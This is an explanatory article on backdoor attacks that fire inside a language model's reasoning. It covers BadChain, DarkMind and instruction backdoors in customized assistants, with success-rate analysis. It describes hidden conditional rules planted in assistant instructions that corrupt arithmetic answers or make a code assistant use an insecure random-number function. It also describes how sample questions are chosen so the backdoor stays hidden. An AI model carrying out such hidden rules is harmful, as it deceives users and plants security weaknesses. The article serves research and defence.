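# Backdoor triggers that activate inside a language model's own reasoning

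## Backdoors, chains of thought and where a trigger can sit

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The behaviour itself is called the payload. On every other input the model works as its users expect, so a person who tests it without knowing the trigger will see nothing wrong. Researchers usually report two figures for such an attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered cases that end in the wrong or attacker-chosen answer, though papers differ in how they count it. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on questions that do not set off the backdoor. An attacker wants a high ASR and a clean accuracy as close as possible to that of an untouched model.

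The idea of a backdoor trigger comes from computer vision. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that target reasoning, traces it to BadNets, a 2017 attack whose inventors put a trigger into some training images so that the model learned to link it to a label they chose. Attackers of language models first used inserted characters or sentences as triggers, and later ones that were harder to spot, such as a writing style or a sentence structure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still describes backdoors in the terms of that period. NIST (2025) classes them as a kind of poisoning, meaning an attack on a model during its training. The *backdoor pattern* entry in its online glossary defines the trigger as a change or insertion that someone applies to a data sample, such as a square of white pixels on a picture.

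That account assumes that the attacker interfered with training and that the trigger is added to the input. Some attacks on models that reason in writing do not require interfering with training, and some more recent ones do not require adding a trigger to the input.

### Chains of thought and the notation for them

A large language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on everything before it, including what the model has already written. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Suppose a user asks how many pencils a shop has if it holds 3 boxes of 12 and then buys 5 more pencils. The model writes that 3 times 12 is 36, then that 36 plus 5 is 41, and answers 41. If it had written 37 in the first step, it would very likely have added 5 to 37 in the second.

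Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DarkMind*, an attack on customized assistants, give a compact notation for this. The query, the text the user sends, is $q$. The reasoning steps are $r_1$ to $r_n$, and the final answer is $R$:

$$R = f(q,\; r_1 \oplus r_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus r_n)$$

The sign $\oplus$ joins the steps in order, and $f$ is the process that turns the query and the steps into a result. A prime marks anything a backdoor has altered, so $r'_i$ is a corrupted step and $R'$ is a corrupted answer. In the pencil example, $n$ is 2, $r_1$ is the multiplication, $r_2$ is the addition and $R$ is 41.

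The most important distinction is between query triggers and latent triggers. A query trigger is a condition on $q$, so the user's text has to contain something specific. A latent trigger is a condition on the steps $r_1$ to $r_n$, and $q$ stays exactly as the user wrote it. A backdoor whose latent trigger was addition would activate at $r_2$ of the pencil problem, although the question contains no unusual word or symbol.

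### Customized assistants

One way to plant a backdoor without access to the model's internals is to write it into the instructions of a customized assistant. Such an assistant is a general model to which a third-party developer has added standing instructions before offering it to users. The best-known examples are OpenAI's custom GPTs. *GPTs in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, describes them as versions of ChatGPT that a builder configures for one purpose, with instructions that set their behaviour, tone, goals and boundaries. The model reads these instructions before every query, but the user normally sees only the assistant's name, its description and some sample questions. Guo and colleagues put the number of community-made GPTs in OpenAI's store at over 3 million.

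According to the help page, builders cannot view users' conversations with their GPTs. A malicious builder therefore controls what the model reads first but not the user's query, so a backdoor that needs a secret phrase in the query would stay inactive unless a user happened to type it.

OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement of custom GPTs for December 11, 2026 and is moving their creators to plugins, which bundle reusable instructions with files and connected apps. A GPT's instructions become a "skill" that ChatGPT loads when needed, according to Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026). The model still reads instructions that someone other than the user may have written, and the attacks on customized assistants depend on that.

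### BadChain

*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, ICLR 2024) showed that an attacker could backdoor a model's reasoning through the prompt alone, without touching its training. Its targets included commercial models that outsiders can only send text to and read text from. Chain-of-thought prompts at the time often included a few worked examples, placed before the real question for the model to imitate. BadChain corrupts some of these examples.

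In a corrupted example the question contains the trigger. The solution goes through its ordinary steps, then takes one extra step that performs some plausible-looking operation, and the stated answer is whatever follows from that step. For arithmetic, Xiang and colleagues chose to multiply the result by 2.1, an arbitrary number. A model with these examples in front of it picks up the pattern. When the trigger turns up in the real query, the model solves the problem, adds the extra step and scales the answer; when the trigger is missing, it solves the problem normally. In their illustration a forecast of GDP that should come to 20.8284 comes out 2.1 times as large, at about 43.7. In the notation above, the altered answer is

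$$R' = f(\tilde q,\; r_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus r_n \oplus r^*)$$

where $\tilde q$ is the query with the trigger added and $r^*$ is the extra step. The steps $r_1$ to $r_n$ can all be correct.

The trigger was either a short non-word string or a rare phrase with little connection to the question's subject. Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker can add it to the user's prompt, either because the user has hired a dishonest prompt-writing service or because the attacker intercepts the message. This is a strong assumption, and Guo and colleagues' main complaint about earlier reasoning attacks is that such attacks need this access. The prompt-writing service is probably the more convincing scenario, because someone who can rewrite messages in transit could use a cruder attack, such as changing a number in the question.

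#### What the 97% measures

Xiang and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks: three on mathematics, two on commonsense questions and one on joining the last letters of words. They ran each with ordinary chain of thought and with self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from ten attempts. The average attack success rate was 76.6% on Llama2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.1% on PaLM2 and 97.0% on GPT-4.

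The GPT-4 figure that people quote is an average over both kinds of trigger, both reasoning strategies and all six benchmarks. It counts every case in which the model carried out the malicious operation, even if its earlier work was wrong. (The paper words its definition loosely, but this reading fits the numbers.) A stricter measure counts only the cases in which the model reached exactly the wrong answer that the attacker intended, which requires it to have solved the problem correctly first. Averaged in the same way from the paper's results, that figure is about 83% for GPT-4. The two measures differ most on MATH, a set of competition problems. With the non-word trigger and ordinary chain of thought, the ASR there was 82.4% and the stricter rate was 47.1%. GPT-4 got 71.5% of the MATH problems right without any attack.

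The attack mostly preserved clean accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-4 scored 91.2% with clean examples and 90.9% under the non-word version of the attack. Weaker models sometimes lost more accuracy. Llama2's score on GSM8K fell from 49.6% to 30.5% under the phrase version, a drop that a user might notice.

The attack depends on the extra malicious step. Two versions of an earlier attack put a trigger into the example questions and changed the answers but left out this step, and neither succeeded more than 18.3% of the time on any benchmark. Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger phrase. It usually connected the phrase with the additional multiplication after seeing BadChain's examples, but replied that the phrase seemed to play no significant role after seeing the earlier attack's examples. A model's explanation of its own output is weak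 evidence about what caused it, but the difference in success rates also suggests that the extra step matters.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four models and the most vulnerable, and self-consistency, which raises accuracy, left the ASR equal or higher in 41 of 48 comparisons. But the pattern does not hold between every pair of models. PaLM2 was less accurate than GPT-3.5 without an attack (about 66% against 76%, on averages from the paper's results) and still slightly easier to attack. With only four models, none newer than 2023, these results cannot settle whether the relation holds for current ones.

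The attack also depended closely on the text of the prompt. In the corrupted examples, the trigger came at the end of the question. When the researchers moved it to the middle of the query, the ASR on GSM8K dropped from 97.0% to 6.0%, and at the beginning it was 10.0%. Position hardly affected the ASR on the commonsense and letter tasks. The researchers also tried two defences that scramble the worked examples. Shuffling the order of the steps cut the ASR on GSM8K to 37.7%, but GPT-4's accuracy with clean examples fell from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words cut the ASR to 0.4% and GPT-4's clean accuracy to 53.5%.

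### Two questions to ask of any attack

BadChain corrupts the model's reasoning, but its trigger sits in the query. A filter that reads the user's text before the model answers (input scanning) therefore has access to the trigger, though it may not recognise a rare phrase as one. A label such as "reasoning backdoor" doesn't show where the trigger sits. Neither does the classification that Hu and colleagues propose, which sorts attacks by how they manipulate reasoning. Its "passive" class, in which the model follows a planted rule, includes both attacks that need a trigger in the input and DarkMind, which does not.

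In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) study agents, models that carry out a task in several steps and read the results of their actions as they go. They separate the location of the trigger from the place where the attack does its damage, which comes closer to what a defender needs. The same two questions can be asked of attacks in general: where is the trigger, and where does the attack do its damage?

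The first is where the model tests the condition. There are five candidates:

- The query. BadChain belongs here, and so does the attack on a shopping agent in which a request for sneakers leads the agent to search only one brand's products.
- The instructions, meaning text that the model reads alongside the query. Hu and colleagues describe an attack whose inventors poisoned a model's training so that the presence of a certain instruction produces a behaviour of the attacker's choosing.
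- The reasoning that the model generates. DarkMind's latent triggers are conditions of this kind.
- Material that the model meets in the middle of a task. Yang and colleagues trained a shopping agent to pick a certain brand whenever that brand appeared among its search results, with the user's request unaltered. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that misbehaves if a directory contains a specific file.
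- The internal activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. ShadowCoT, which tampers with attention heads (the components that decide which earlier tokens inform the current one), raises this possibility.

An attacker can store a backdoor's rule in one place and have the model test its condition in another. A DarkMind attacker writes the rule into the custom instructions, and the model applies it to its own reasoning. In the shopping agent, the rule is stored in the trained parameters, while the condition concerns a page of search results. People inspect instructions to find the rule and scan queries to find the condition, so the failure of one inspection is weak evidence about whether the other will work.

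The second question is whether the harm appears in the reasoning, the answer, or both. BadChain harms both, since the model writes a false step and then a false result. The earlier attacks it outperformed targeted only the answer. Yang and colleagues did the opposite, building an agent that always uses one particular translation tool but still returns a correct translation. Anyone who grades only final answers would miss the attack, even though every text the user wanted translated has gone to a service the attacker chose. Some attacks are harder to classify. Hu and colleagues describe a backdoor called Breaking of Thought that makes a model skip its reasoning when the trigger appears and answer at once, often less reliably, so the harm comes from the missing steps.

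Any answer to the first question can occur with any answer to the second, but only the first determines whether an attack falls within the subject of triggers met during reasoning. The subject centres on latent triggers. Triggers in material the model encounters mid-task or in its internal activations are closely related, because the user's query can be entirely ordinary in those cases too. BadChain and other attacks that corrupt the reasoning but are not triggered by it are included for contrast.

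## How one altered step becomes a wrong answer

A baker makes 12 loaves in the morning and 20 in the afternoon and sells them all at 3 dollars each, for a total of 96 dollars. Suppose the model solving this problem has a hidden rule to add 1 to the first number in every addition and leave other arithmetic unchanged. Addition is then an instant trigger, meaning it alters the reasoning at the step where it appears. A model that adds the loaves first gets 33 instead of 32, and 33 × 3 = 99. A model that prices each batch first correctly gets 36 and 60 dollars, then computes (36 + 1) + 60 = 97. The first total is off by 3 dollars instead of 1 because the error is multiplied by the price. A model may take either path on different runs of the same question, so the attacker who wrote the rule can't predict which wrong total a user will see.

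Guo and colleagues give a real example of this spread, a question about recycled cans and newspapers whose correct answer is 12 dollars. In one solution the model altered only the final sum and answered 13. In another it also wrongly applied the rule to the multiplications and answered 29.

They call a payload of this kind non-targeted, because the attacker wants a wrong answer but doesn't choose which one. A targeted payload aims at a particular result. In the DarkMind experiments, the targeted payloads multiply a numerical result by a fixed factor, move a multiple-choice answer one letter along, swap true and false, or reverse a string of letters. Their triggers are retrospective, so the model checks for them after it has finished reasoning and then changes the result. A rule that doubled the baker's takings would give 192 dollars on both paths if the model had first reached 96. This condition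 matters a great deal for interpreting the success rates.

### Why the later steps agree with the error

When the model multiplies 33 by 3, it takes the 33 from the text it has just written, and the multiplication is correct. A reader who checks each line against the one before it will find nothing wrong after the altered addition, and can catch the error only by returning to the question and adding 12 and 20 again. Guo and colleagues call this a snowball effect.

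Models sometimes correct a bad step. Several groups have studied this without a backdoor, by planting an error in a chain of thought and letting the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts the continuations by whether the model ignores, corrects, or follows the planted step. In one example from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, the planted step gave the premises that A is left of B and B is left of C, then wrongly concluded that A must be to the right of C. The model continued with the order C, A, B, which fits the false conclusion but contradicts the premise that B is left of C.

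How often models follow the error is less clear. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes following it as typical, even for models trained to reason, and attributes this to training that rewards a correct final answer regardless of the steps. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports more varied behaviour. Some models detected arithmetic errors and still reached the right answer, while others continued despite the contradiction. One model changed its approach after a planted error without mentioning the error. Deleting steps or adding unnecessary ones hardly affected the stronger models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 98% when steps were missing, but Llama 3.1 8B lost three points.

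A backdoor in an assistant's instructions probably spreads more reliably than a planted error. A model can correct a planted error by redoing the sum. But a hidden rule stays in the instructions, so a model that redoes the baker's addition may apply the rule again and get the same 33. This is an inference, since these three studies planted errors, not rules.

An altered reasoning step does not always change the answer. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes training that corrupted only the private reasoning of models that think before they answer, and reports that it was surprisingly hard to make the corruption reach the answer. In a few samples, the model reasoned its way out of the planted logic. In most, the answer did not follow from the reasoning, as if the model had written 33 loaves in its notes and then told the user 96 dollars.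 The paper interprets this as a sign that the written reasoning did not fully determine the answer. If so, an altered step is dangerous only to the extent that the model uses it.

### Taking a majority of several chains

Self-consistency, which returns the most common answer from several attempts, is a common way to make reasoning more reliable. With $N$ chains for one query that end in the answers $a_1$ to $a_N$, the system returns

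$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when chain $k$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The experiments in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used 40 chains per question and improved arithmetic accuracy on all four models tested. For PaLM 540B, a large Google model, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rise from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K.

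Voting over sampled answers relies on an assumption described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), that different sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same correct answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different wrong answers. A correct answer can therefore win with well under half the votes. When the assumption fails, voting makes things worse, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) shows for small models on hard science questions, with no attacker involved. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

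A backdoor can make the wrong answer the most likely one. Suppose each of five chains is corrupted independently with probability $p$, and that all corrupted chains give the same wrong answer. The corrupted answer wins if it has at least three votes:

$$P(\text{corrupted majority}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If each of five independent reasoning chains reaches the attacker's answer with probability $p$, a majority vote returns that answer 99.1% of the time at $p = 0.9$, 68.3% at 0.6 and 31.7% at 0.4. Voting makes the more common result even more likely, so it helps the attacker when $p$ is above one half and the user when it is below.

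Corrupted chains are less likely to outvote the correct answer when they disagree with each other. In the baker's case, suppose each chain is corrupted 60% of the time and the corrupted chains split evenly between 99 and 97 dollars. Then 96 gets 40% of the votes on average and each wrong total gets 30%. With ties broken at random, the correct answer wins about 45% of the time, compared with 31.7% if every corrupted chain gave 99. Voting therefore gives some protection against a non-targeted payload, but in this example the user still gets a wrong total about 55% of the time.

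Guo and colleagues ran DarkMind under self-consistency with five chains and measured much smaller rises than the formula predicts. In an earlier version of their paper, the average attack success rate on the five arithmetic benchmarks rose by between 0.1 and 2.4 percentage points. With the rule that alters a number in each addition, GPT-4o's rate on GSM8K rose from 90.5% to 92.1%, where the formula gives about 99%. GPT-3.5's rate on joining the last letters of words rose from 15.4% with one chain to 17.3%, although the formula predicts a fall to about 3%.

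The rises are probably small because chains for the same question are not altered independently. Some questions lead to an addition on almost every path, and the model alters nearly all of their chains. On others, the condition rarely arises or the model can't carry out the payload, so nearly all of the chains are unaffected. If 90% of chains are altered on average across such questions, the rate stays near 90% after a vote. The rises are also small enough to be partly noise, because each result comes from 100 questions run three times. The results still show that self-consistency does not defend against DarkMind, as Xiang and colleagues found for BadChain.

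### Success rates by model and task

The table gives DarkMind's results on the tasks without arithmetic, using one reasoning chain per question. The commonsense columns average two benchmarks, CSQA (multiple choice) and StrategyQA (true or false). All the payloads here are targeted. Clean accuracy is the model's score without a backdoor. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Commonsense: clean accuracy | Commonsense: ASR | Last letters: clean accuracy | Last letters: ASR |
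|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70.4% | 26.0% | 46.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3 | 64.3% | 30.4% | 69.0% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.9% | 68.7% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.9% | 67.9% | 98.5% | 95.1% |
| o1 | 80.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |

Success rates vary less between models on arithmetic. DarkMind has two non-targeted payloads for arithmetic, one that alters a number in each addition and one that swaps one operator for another. Averaged over the five arithmetic benchmarks, they succeeded about 96% of the time on o1, 89% on GPT-4o, 76% on GPT-3.5 and 70% on Llama 3. The targeted payload, which multiplies the result, succeeded about 92% of the time on o1, 81% on GPT-4o, and 64% on both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

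Guo and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal, which is fair for the strong models but not for Llama 3. GPT-4o lost half a point on the last-letter task, while Llama 3's accuracy on untriggered last-letter questions fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. On GSM8K, the rule that swaps one arithmetic operator for another lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 65.3% to 49.2%. A user would have a decent chance of noticing a decline that large.

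The introduction to the November 2025 version of the paper incorrectly gives o1's ASR as above 93.8% across the reasoning domains. In the same paper's commonsense results, o1's ASR was only 68.5% on CSQA and 75.4% on StrategyQA, rising to 70.1% and 81.5% under self-consistency. The paper also gives 93.8% as the share of triggers that GPT-4o acted on at the third step of its reasoning on GSM8K, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. It is better to report o1's results separately for the three domains than as a single number.

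### What the success rate counts

For non-targeted payloads, Guo and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered cases in which the final answer is wrong. This includes every mistake the model would have made anyway, so an attack that did nothing would still have a high ASR if the model was weak and the benchmark hard.

With no backdoor, Llama 3 solved 21.8% of the MATH competition problems, so 78.2% of its answers were wrong. The reported attack success rates (ASRs) for the two non-targeted payloads are 50.4% and 65.5%. Taken at face value, these would mean the attack made the model more accurate. The targeted payload's 54.2% ASR is just as odd. By the paper's definition, a success requires the attacker's crafted answer, here the correct result times a factor, and Llama 3 could find the correct result only 21.8% of the time.

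Triggered problems may be easier than the rest of MATH, since a solution that contains a plain addition is likely to be elementary. This would explain all three numbers, but it would also make 78.2% the wrong baseline. If Llama 3 could solve at least 54.2% of the triggered problems, it would get at most 45.8% of them wrong without any attack, and the attack could account for as little as five points of the 50.4% ASR. This bound is rough because the triggers differ between payloads, so the problems may differ too. Alternatively, the evaluation may have counted the targeted payload as a success whenever the model multiplied its own result, whether or not that result was correct. That would explain the 54.2% but not the other two figures. Measuring each model's accuracy on the same triggered questions with the backdoor removed would settle the question, but the paper's tables report each ASR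 beside an accuracy from 200 questions sampled from the whole benchmark.

This problem nearly disappears for a model that makes few mistakes. o1 scored 100% on GSM8K without a backdoor, so nearly all of its wrong answers with one come from the attack. The two non-targeted payloads produced wrong answers 100% and 93.6% of the time.

On StrategyQA's true-or-false questions, the payload inverts the correct answer, so a model that gets a question wrong unaided has already given the attacker's answer. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 25.0% of the questions with no backdoor, and its ASR with one was 35.4%. For Llama 3, the figures were 36.0% and 47.4%. The two earlier attacks that Xiang and colleagues used for comparison never made any of the four models carry out the malicious step on StrategyQA, but the models still gave the attacker's target answer between 21% and 42% of the time.

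The choice of payload can shift the ASR as much as the choice of model. Guo and colleagues compared DarkMind with BadChain on StrategyQA by having both attacks make GPT-4o answer "false" whenever a common word appeared in the question. DarkMind scored 93% and BadChain 52%. With the inverting payload, DarkMind had scored 68.6% on the same model and benchmark. That payload requires the model to find the right answer before reversing it, while always answering "false" requires no reasoning. BadChain's 52% is hard to interpret, because a model that ignored the trigger would still say "false" about half the time if the questions were evenly balanced. In another comparison, with a rare phrase in the query, BadChain reached only 10% on arithmetic and commonsense tasks. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to giving it one corrupted example where the original attack used several.

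### Are better reasoners easier to attack?

A targeted payload can fail because the model does not solve the task, does not recognise that the trigger condition is met, or botches the change to the answer. Failing to solve the task gives the user no useful protection, since they still do not get a correct answer. This is a problem for the conclusion that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable, which Guo and colleagues draw from results like those in the table and Xiang and colleagues had drawn earlier.

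BadChain reports both the ASR and a stricter rate that requires the attacker's exact answer. Comparing them partly separates how often a model follows the backdoor from how well it does the mathematics. On MATH, with the non-word trigger and ordinary chain of thought, Llama 2 had exactly the same ASR as GPT-4, but its stricter rate was 5.0% against GPT-4's 47.1%. Llama 2 followed the backdoor as often as GPT-4 on these problems but was much worse at the mathematics. GPT-4's average ASR across all six benchmarks is still much higher than Llama 2's, so mathematical skill doesn't explain the whole difference between them.

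The DarkMind results on CSQA point to something more specific. If a model recognised every trigger and executed every payload perfectly, its ASR would roughly equal its clean accuracy. o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash come close to that ceiling:

- o1 solved 75.5% of questions and had an ASR of 68.5%.
- GPT-4o solved 73.0% and had an ASR of 67.2%.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 73.8% and had an ASR of 66.5%.
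- GPT-3.5 solved 65.7% and had an ASR of 16.7%.
- Llama 3 solved 64.5% and had an ASR of 13.4%.

The small differences among the top three models mostly reflect how many questions each can answer. GPT-3.5 fell short because it mostly noticed the trigger but then failed to alter the answer as instructed. It solved nearly two thirds of the questions, and its trigger success rate (TSR), which measures how well a model recognises that the trigger condition is met, was 81.2% on CSQA against o1's 90.3%, and 96.0% on StrategyQA against 98.1%.

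The results support a link between capability and vulnerability, but the relevant capability looks more like following a long conditional instruction than like reasoning. This is a problem for customized assistants, because their builders want models that follow long instructions. The results leave open whether better reasoning on its own makes a model easier or harder to attack. A model that reasons more carefully might follow a hidden rule more faithfully, or it might notice that the rule makes no sense, as a few of the poisoned reasoning models did. The five models differ in size, training and maker, so comparing them can't separate these possibilities.

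Results on newer models would help, but there are hardly any. No independent group appears to have published a replication of DarkMind on 2025 or 2026 models. The newest model in Guo and colleagues' tests is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which replaced GPT-4o-mini in the later version of the paper. Both versions describe the same two mistakes in applying the addition rule, in almost the same words, but the earlier one attributes them to GPT-4o-mini and the later one to Gemini. Both models may have made these mistakes, but someone should check whether they did.

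Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, repeat the claim that stronger models are more vulnerable, citing Xiang and colleagues. Their experiments use triggers in the user's query, so they don't test the claim for latent triggers. They do separately report how often the malicious step appears and how often the model gives the attacker's answer. A replication of DarkMind would need both rates, along with each model's accuracy on the triggered questions before the backdoor is added.

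## Hidden rules in a customized assistant's instructions

A DarkMind rule is a conditional instruction in ordinary text. A developer builds an assistant, includes the rule in its custom instructions and publishes it. This takes very little technical skill and no access to the model's weights, its training data or anyone's messages. The assistant runs on the servers of a company that users may have good reason to trust.

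In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) had already tried this with triggers in the user's query. They describe it as the first such attack on applications built on customized models. In their scenario, an attacker offers a ready-made assistant for a routine job, such as sorting product reviews, and a customer builds it into an application. The attacker keeps the instructions private, as honest providers do to protect their work.

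### Rules about the user's text

Zhang and colleagues gave the model a task description, one backdoor rule, four correctly labelled examples and a text to classify. The rule named a condition and the label to return when the condition held. They tried three kinds of condition:

- A word. The experimenters inserted a short meaningless string into the text.
- A sentence structure. They used software to rephrase each text so that it opened with a subordinate clause, as in "When it arrived, the soup was cold."
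- A topic. The rule might return "negative" for all world news, whatever its tone. Nobody has to alter any text, because some of it will be about world news anyway.

For the topic rule, the researchers had the model state the topic before the sentiment. This closely resembles DarkMind, since the model has already written the topic when it applies the rule. The attack still counts as a query trigger because the condition concerns the user's text.

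The table gives average ASRs, calculated from the paper's results, on DBPedia, a set of texts about things such as companies, villages and films. For the word and structure rules, the model sorted texts into 14 classes, so random guessing would produce the attacker's label about 7% of the time. For the topic rule, it chose only between positive and negative, so guessing would produce the attacker's label 50% of the time.

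| Model | Word | Sentence structure | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 74% | 47% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 69% | 97% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87% | 69% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 78% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99% | 96% | 97% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the commercial models' higher rates to their greater ability to follow instructions. Another of their tests fits this explanation. When they surrounded the word rule with other instructions, 1,084 words in total, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku still followed it more than 99% of the time on a two-way sentiment task. Llama 2's rate fell from 96.7% to 48.3%, about what guessing would give.

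The topic rule did not always work. When the researchers used "legitimate" (as opposed to spam) as the triggering topic for a set of text messages, GPT-4 returned the attacker's label only 58.5% or 69.0% of the time, depending on the label. They suggest that the models struggle to recognise spam, but that can't be the whole reason for GPT-4, which sorted 97.3% of the same messages correctly when spam detection was its only task. "Legitimate" isn't a topic in the way sport is, and the model may not have treated it as one. Clean accuracy also suffered. GPT-3.5's fell from 89.0% to as low as 62.5%, while in most of the other tests the loss was under five points.

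A written rule worked much better than corrupted examples. Zhang and colleagues compared their word rule with an older attack that gives the model two mislabelled examples and no rule. On the sentiment task, models returned the attacker's label 39.5% to 53.0% of the time under the older attack, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 89.5% to 100% of the time under the written rule. Adding mislabelled examples to the rule weakened it on some models. With two of eight examples corrupted, GPT-3.5's rate on product reviews dropped from 99.2% to 47.8%. BadChain succeeded with corrupted examples, but its examples spelled out a malicious step rather than showing only a wrong answer.

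The rule also worked on tasks other than classification. When the researchers told the models to answer any triggered GSM8K problem with a preset number, GPT-4 did so 94.0% of the time and Mistral 12.0%. They also added a rule to the published instructions of a real writing assistant from OpenAI's store, telling it to refuse any text that contained the trigger word. It refused 85% of the time, and the quality of its other summaries hardly changed.

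Word and structure triggers must appear in the input text, and in Zhang and colleagues' scenario the attacker sends triggered text to the application. This is plausible for a spam filter, because a spammer who supplied the filter could put the trigger in his own messages. It is much less plausible for a mathematics assistant, because its users write the queries.

### Moving the condition into the reasoning

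Guo and colleagues describe the earlier attack as one that manipulates the user's query. That is true of its word and structure rules, but its topic rule leaves the query unchanged, so DarkMind is not the first attack of this kind to do so. DarkMind's new feature is its latent trigger, which can be an arithmetic operation, a common word or a single letter in the model's reasoning steps. The same question can set off the backdoor on one run and not on another, depending on the steps the model takes.

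This trigger differs from a topic trigger partly in degree. Whether a solution contains an addition depends heavily on the question, so someone who knew the rule could often guess from the query whether it would apply. But the query need not contain any particular word, and someone who did not know the rule would have nothing to look for.

This gives the attacker less control, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, because a builder who plants an addition rule can't choose when it will apply or whom it will harm. That matters little to an attacker who wants to mislead many people slightly. Guo and colleagues imagine a news assistant that earns its users' trust and then distorts politically sensitive stories around an election, and a coding assistant that inserts weaknesses into programs. The news example would work just as well with a topic trigger, since the story the user asks about already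 contains the sensitive subject.

#### How the instructions work

The legitimate part of DarkMind's instructions describes the assistant's job and calls for clear, step-by-step reasoning. The backdoor part states the condition, the change to make when it holds, and the operations to leave alone. Guo and colleagues listed those operations to reduce accidental activation, which was a problem with weaker models. In the recycling question, for example, a model also applied a rule about addition to multiplication.

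A retrospective trigger depends on a separate check of the finished solution. On CSQA, GPT-4o's TSR, an F1 score that penalises both missed triggers and false alarms, was 86% with the check and 67% without it. False alarms, cases in which the model found the condition where it was absent, rose from 13 to 44 when the check was removed. If this test used 100 questions, as the main experiments did, the figures imply that only about 52 of them lacked the trigger, so GPT-4o without the check would have raised a false alarm on most of those. Such an assistant would give wrong answers so often that users might well stop using it.

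The model did not always follow even a clearly written rule. In a test on 125 GSM8K questions, GPT-4o altered 75 of the 102 steps that involved addition, according to a count from the paper's results.

#### Example questions that stay clean

A customized assistant shows new users sample questions, which OpenAI calls conversation starters. If one of these set off the backdoor, it could reveal the attack when users are paying the most attention. Guo and colleagues therefore had a model solve each candidate question several times and ranked the questions by how rarely the trigger appeared in the solutions. When the trigger was addition, it appeared in the reasoning for 4% of the starters chosen this way, compared with 23% of those chosen at random.

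Each run of the experiment picked four starters. If the four are independent, a random set would contain at least one that sets off the backdoor about 65% of the time, compared with about 15% for a selected set. The selection makes early exposure less likely, but it has no effect on the questions that users write themselves. It also means that a reviewer who tries an assistant only on its sample questions will learn little about the assistant.

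### The comparison with BadChain

Guo and colleagues compared DarkMind with BadChain twice, both times with the trigger in the user's query, so neither comparison tests the latent trigger that sets DarkMind apart. When the trigger was a common word, DarkMind scored 93% and BadChain 52%. With a rare phrase, DarkMind reached 96%, while BadChain fell to 10% on arithmetic and commonsense tasks and two older attacks fell to 3%.

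The prompts also gave DarkMind an advantage. DarkMind states its rule in words in the instructions, while BadChain has to convey its rule through examples and had only one in the rare-phrase test. Even with more of them, examples are a poor way to teach a rule about a common word, because the word appears in most questions and nothing marks it as the reason for the change.

Guo and colleagues present DarkMind's independence from examples as an advantage, and their tests support this. Adding one or three examples changed its attack success rate by about one percentage point on GPT-4o and by three to four points on Llama 3. But they ran no matching test of BadChain with its usual number of examples. Together with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a written rule far outperforms mislabelled examples, this suggests that the gap between the two attacks mostly reflects the advantage of written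 instructions over examples.

An attacker who controls an assistant's instructions has little reason to rely on corrupted examples, so anyone who reviews such instructions should look for conditional rules as well as odd examples. To learn whether a model acts on a latent trigger more or less easily than on a query trigger, someone would have to test the same rule and payload with the condition placed once in the query and once in the reasoning.

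### The code assistant and the claim about platform checks

The DarkMind paper comes closest to a realistic deployment with GenVerifyCode, a custom GPT that Guo and colleagues built to write functions for verification codes, the short numbers that websites send to customers at login. When the model's reasoning contained certain words related to security, the hidden rule made it use an ordinary random-number function instead of a secure one. Someone who has seen enough of that function's output can work out its internal state and predict the next numbers, so the codes no longer protect the account. In the paper's example, the rest of the code is identical to the clean version. The function still returns a code of the right form, so just running it would not reveal the problem.

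Across five experiments with GPT-4o on the same 50 prompts, the average TSR was 98.0% and the accuracy 97.5%. This shows that the model recognised the condition, but Guo and colleagues give no ASR for this case, so the results don't show how often the insecure function ended up in the code.

The 98.0% is also less impressive than it looks, because the prompts centred on secure random numbers and the security words probably came up in nearly every solution. If 48 of the 50 prompts met the condition, a model that reported "yes" every time would also score 98.0%. The paper does not give the actual share. With an assistant this specialised, the rule may have applied to almost every request. That would make the attack more harmful to the assistant's users but easier to find, since almost any test would trigger it.

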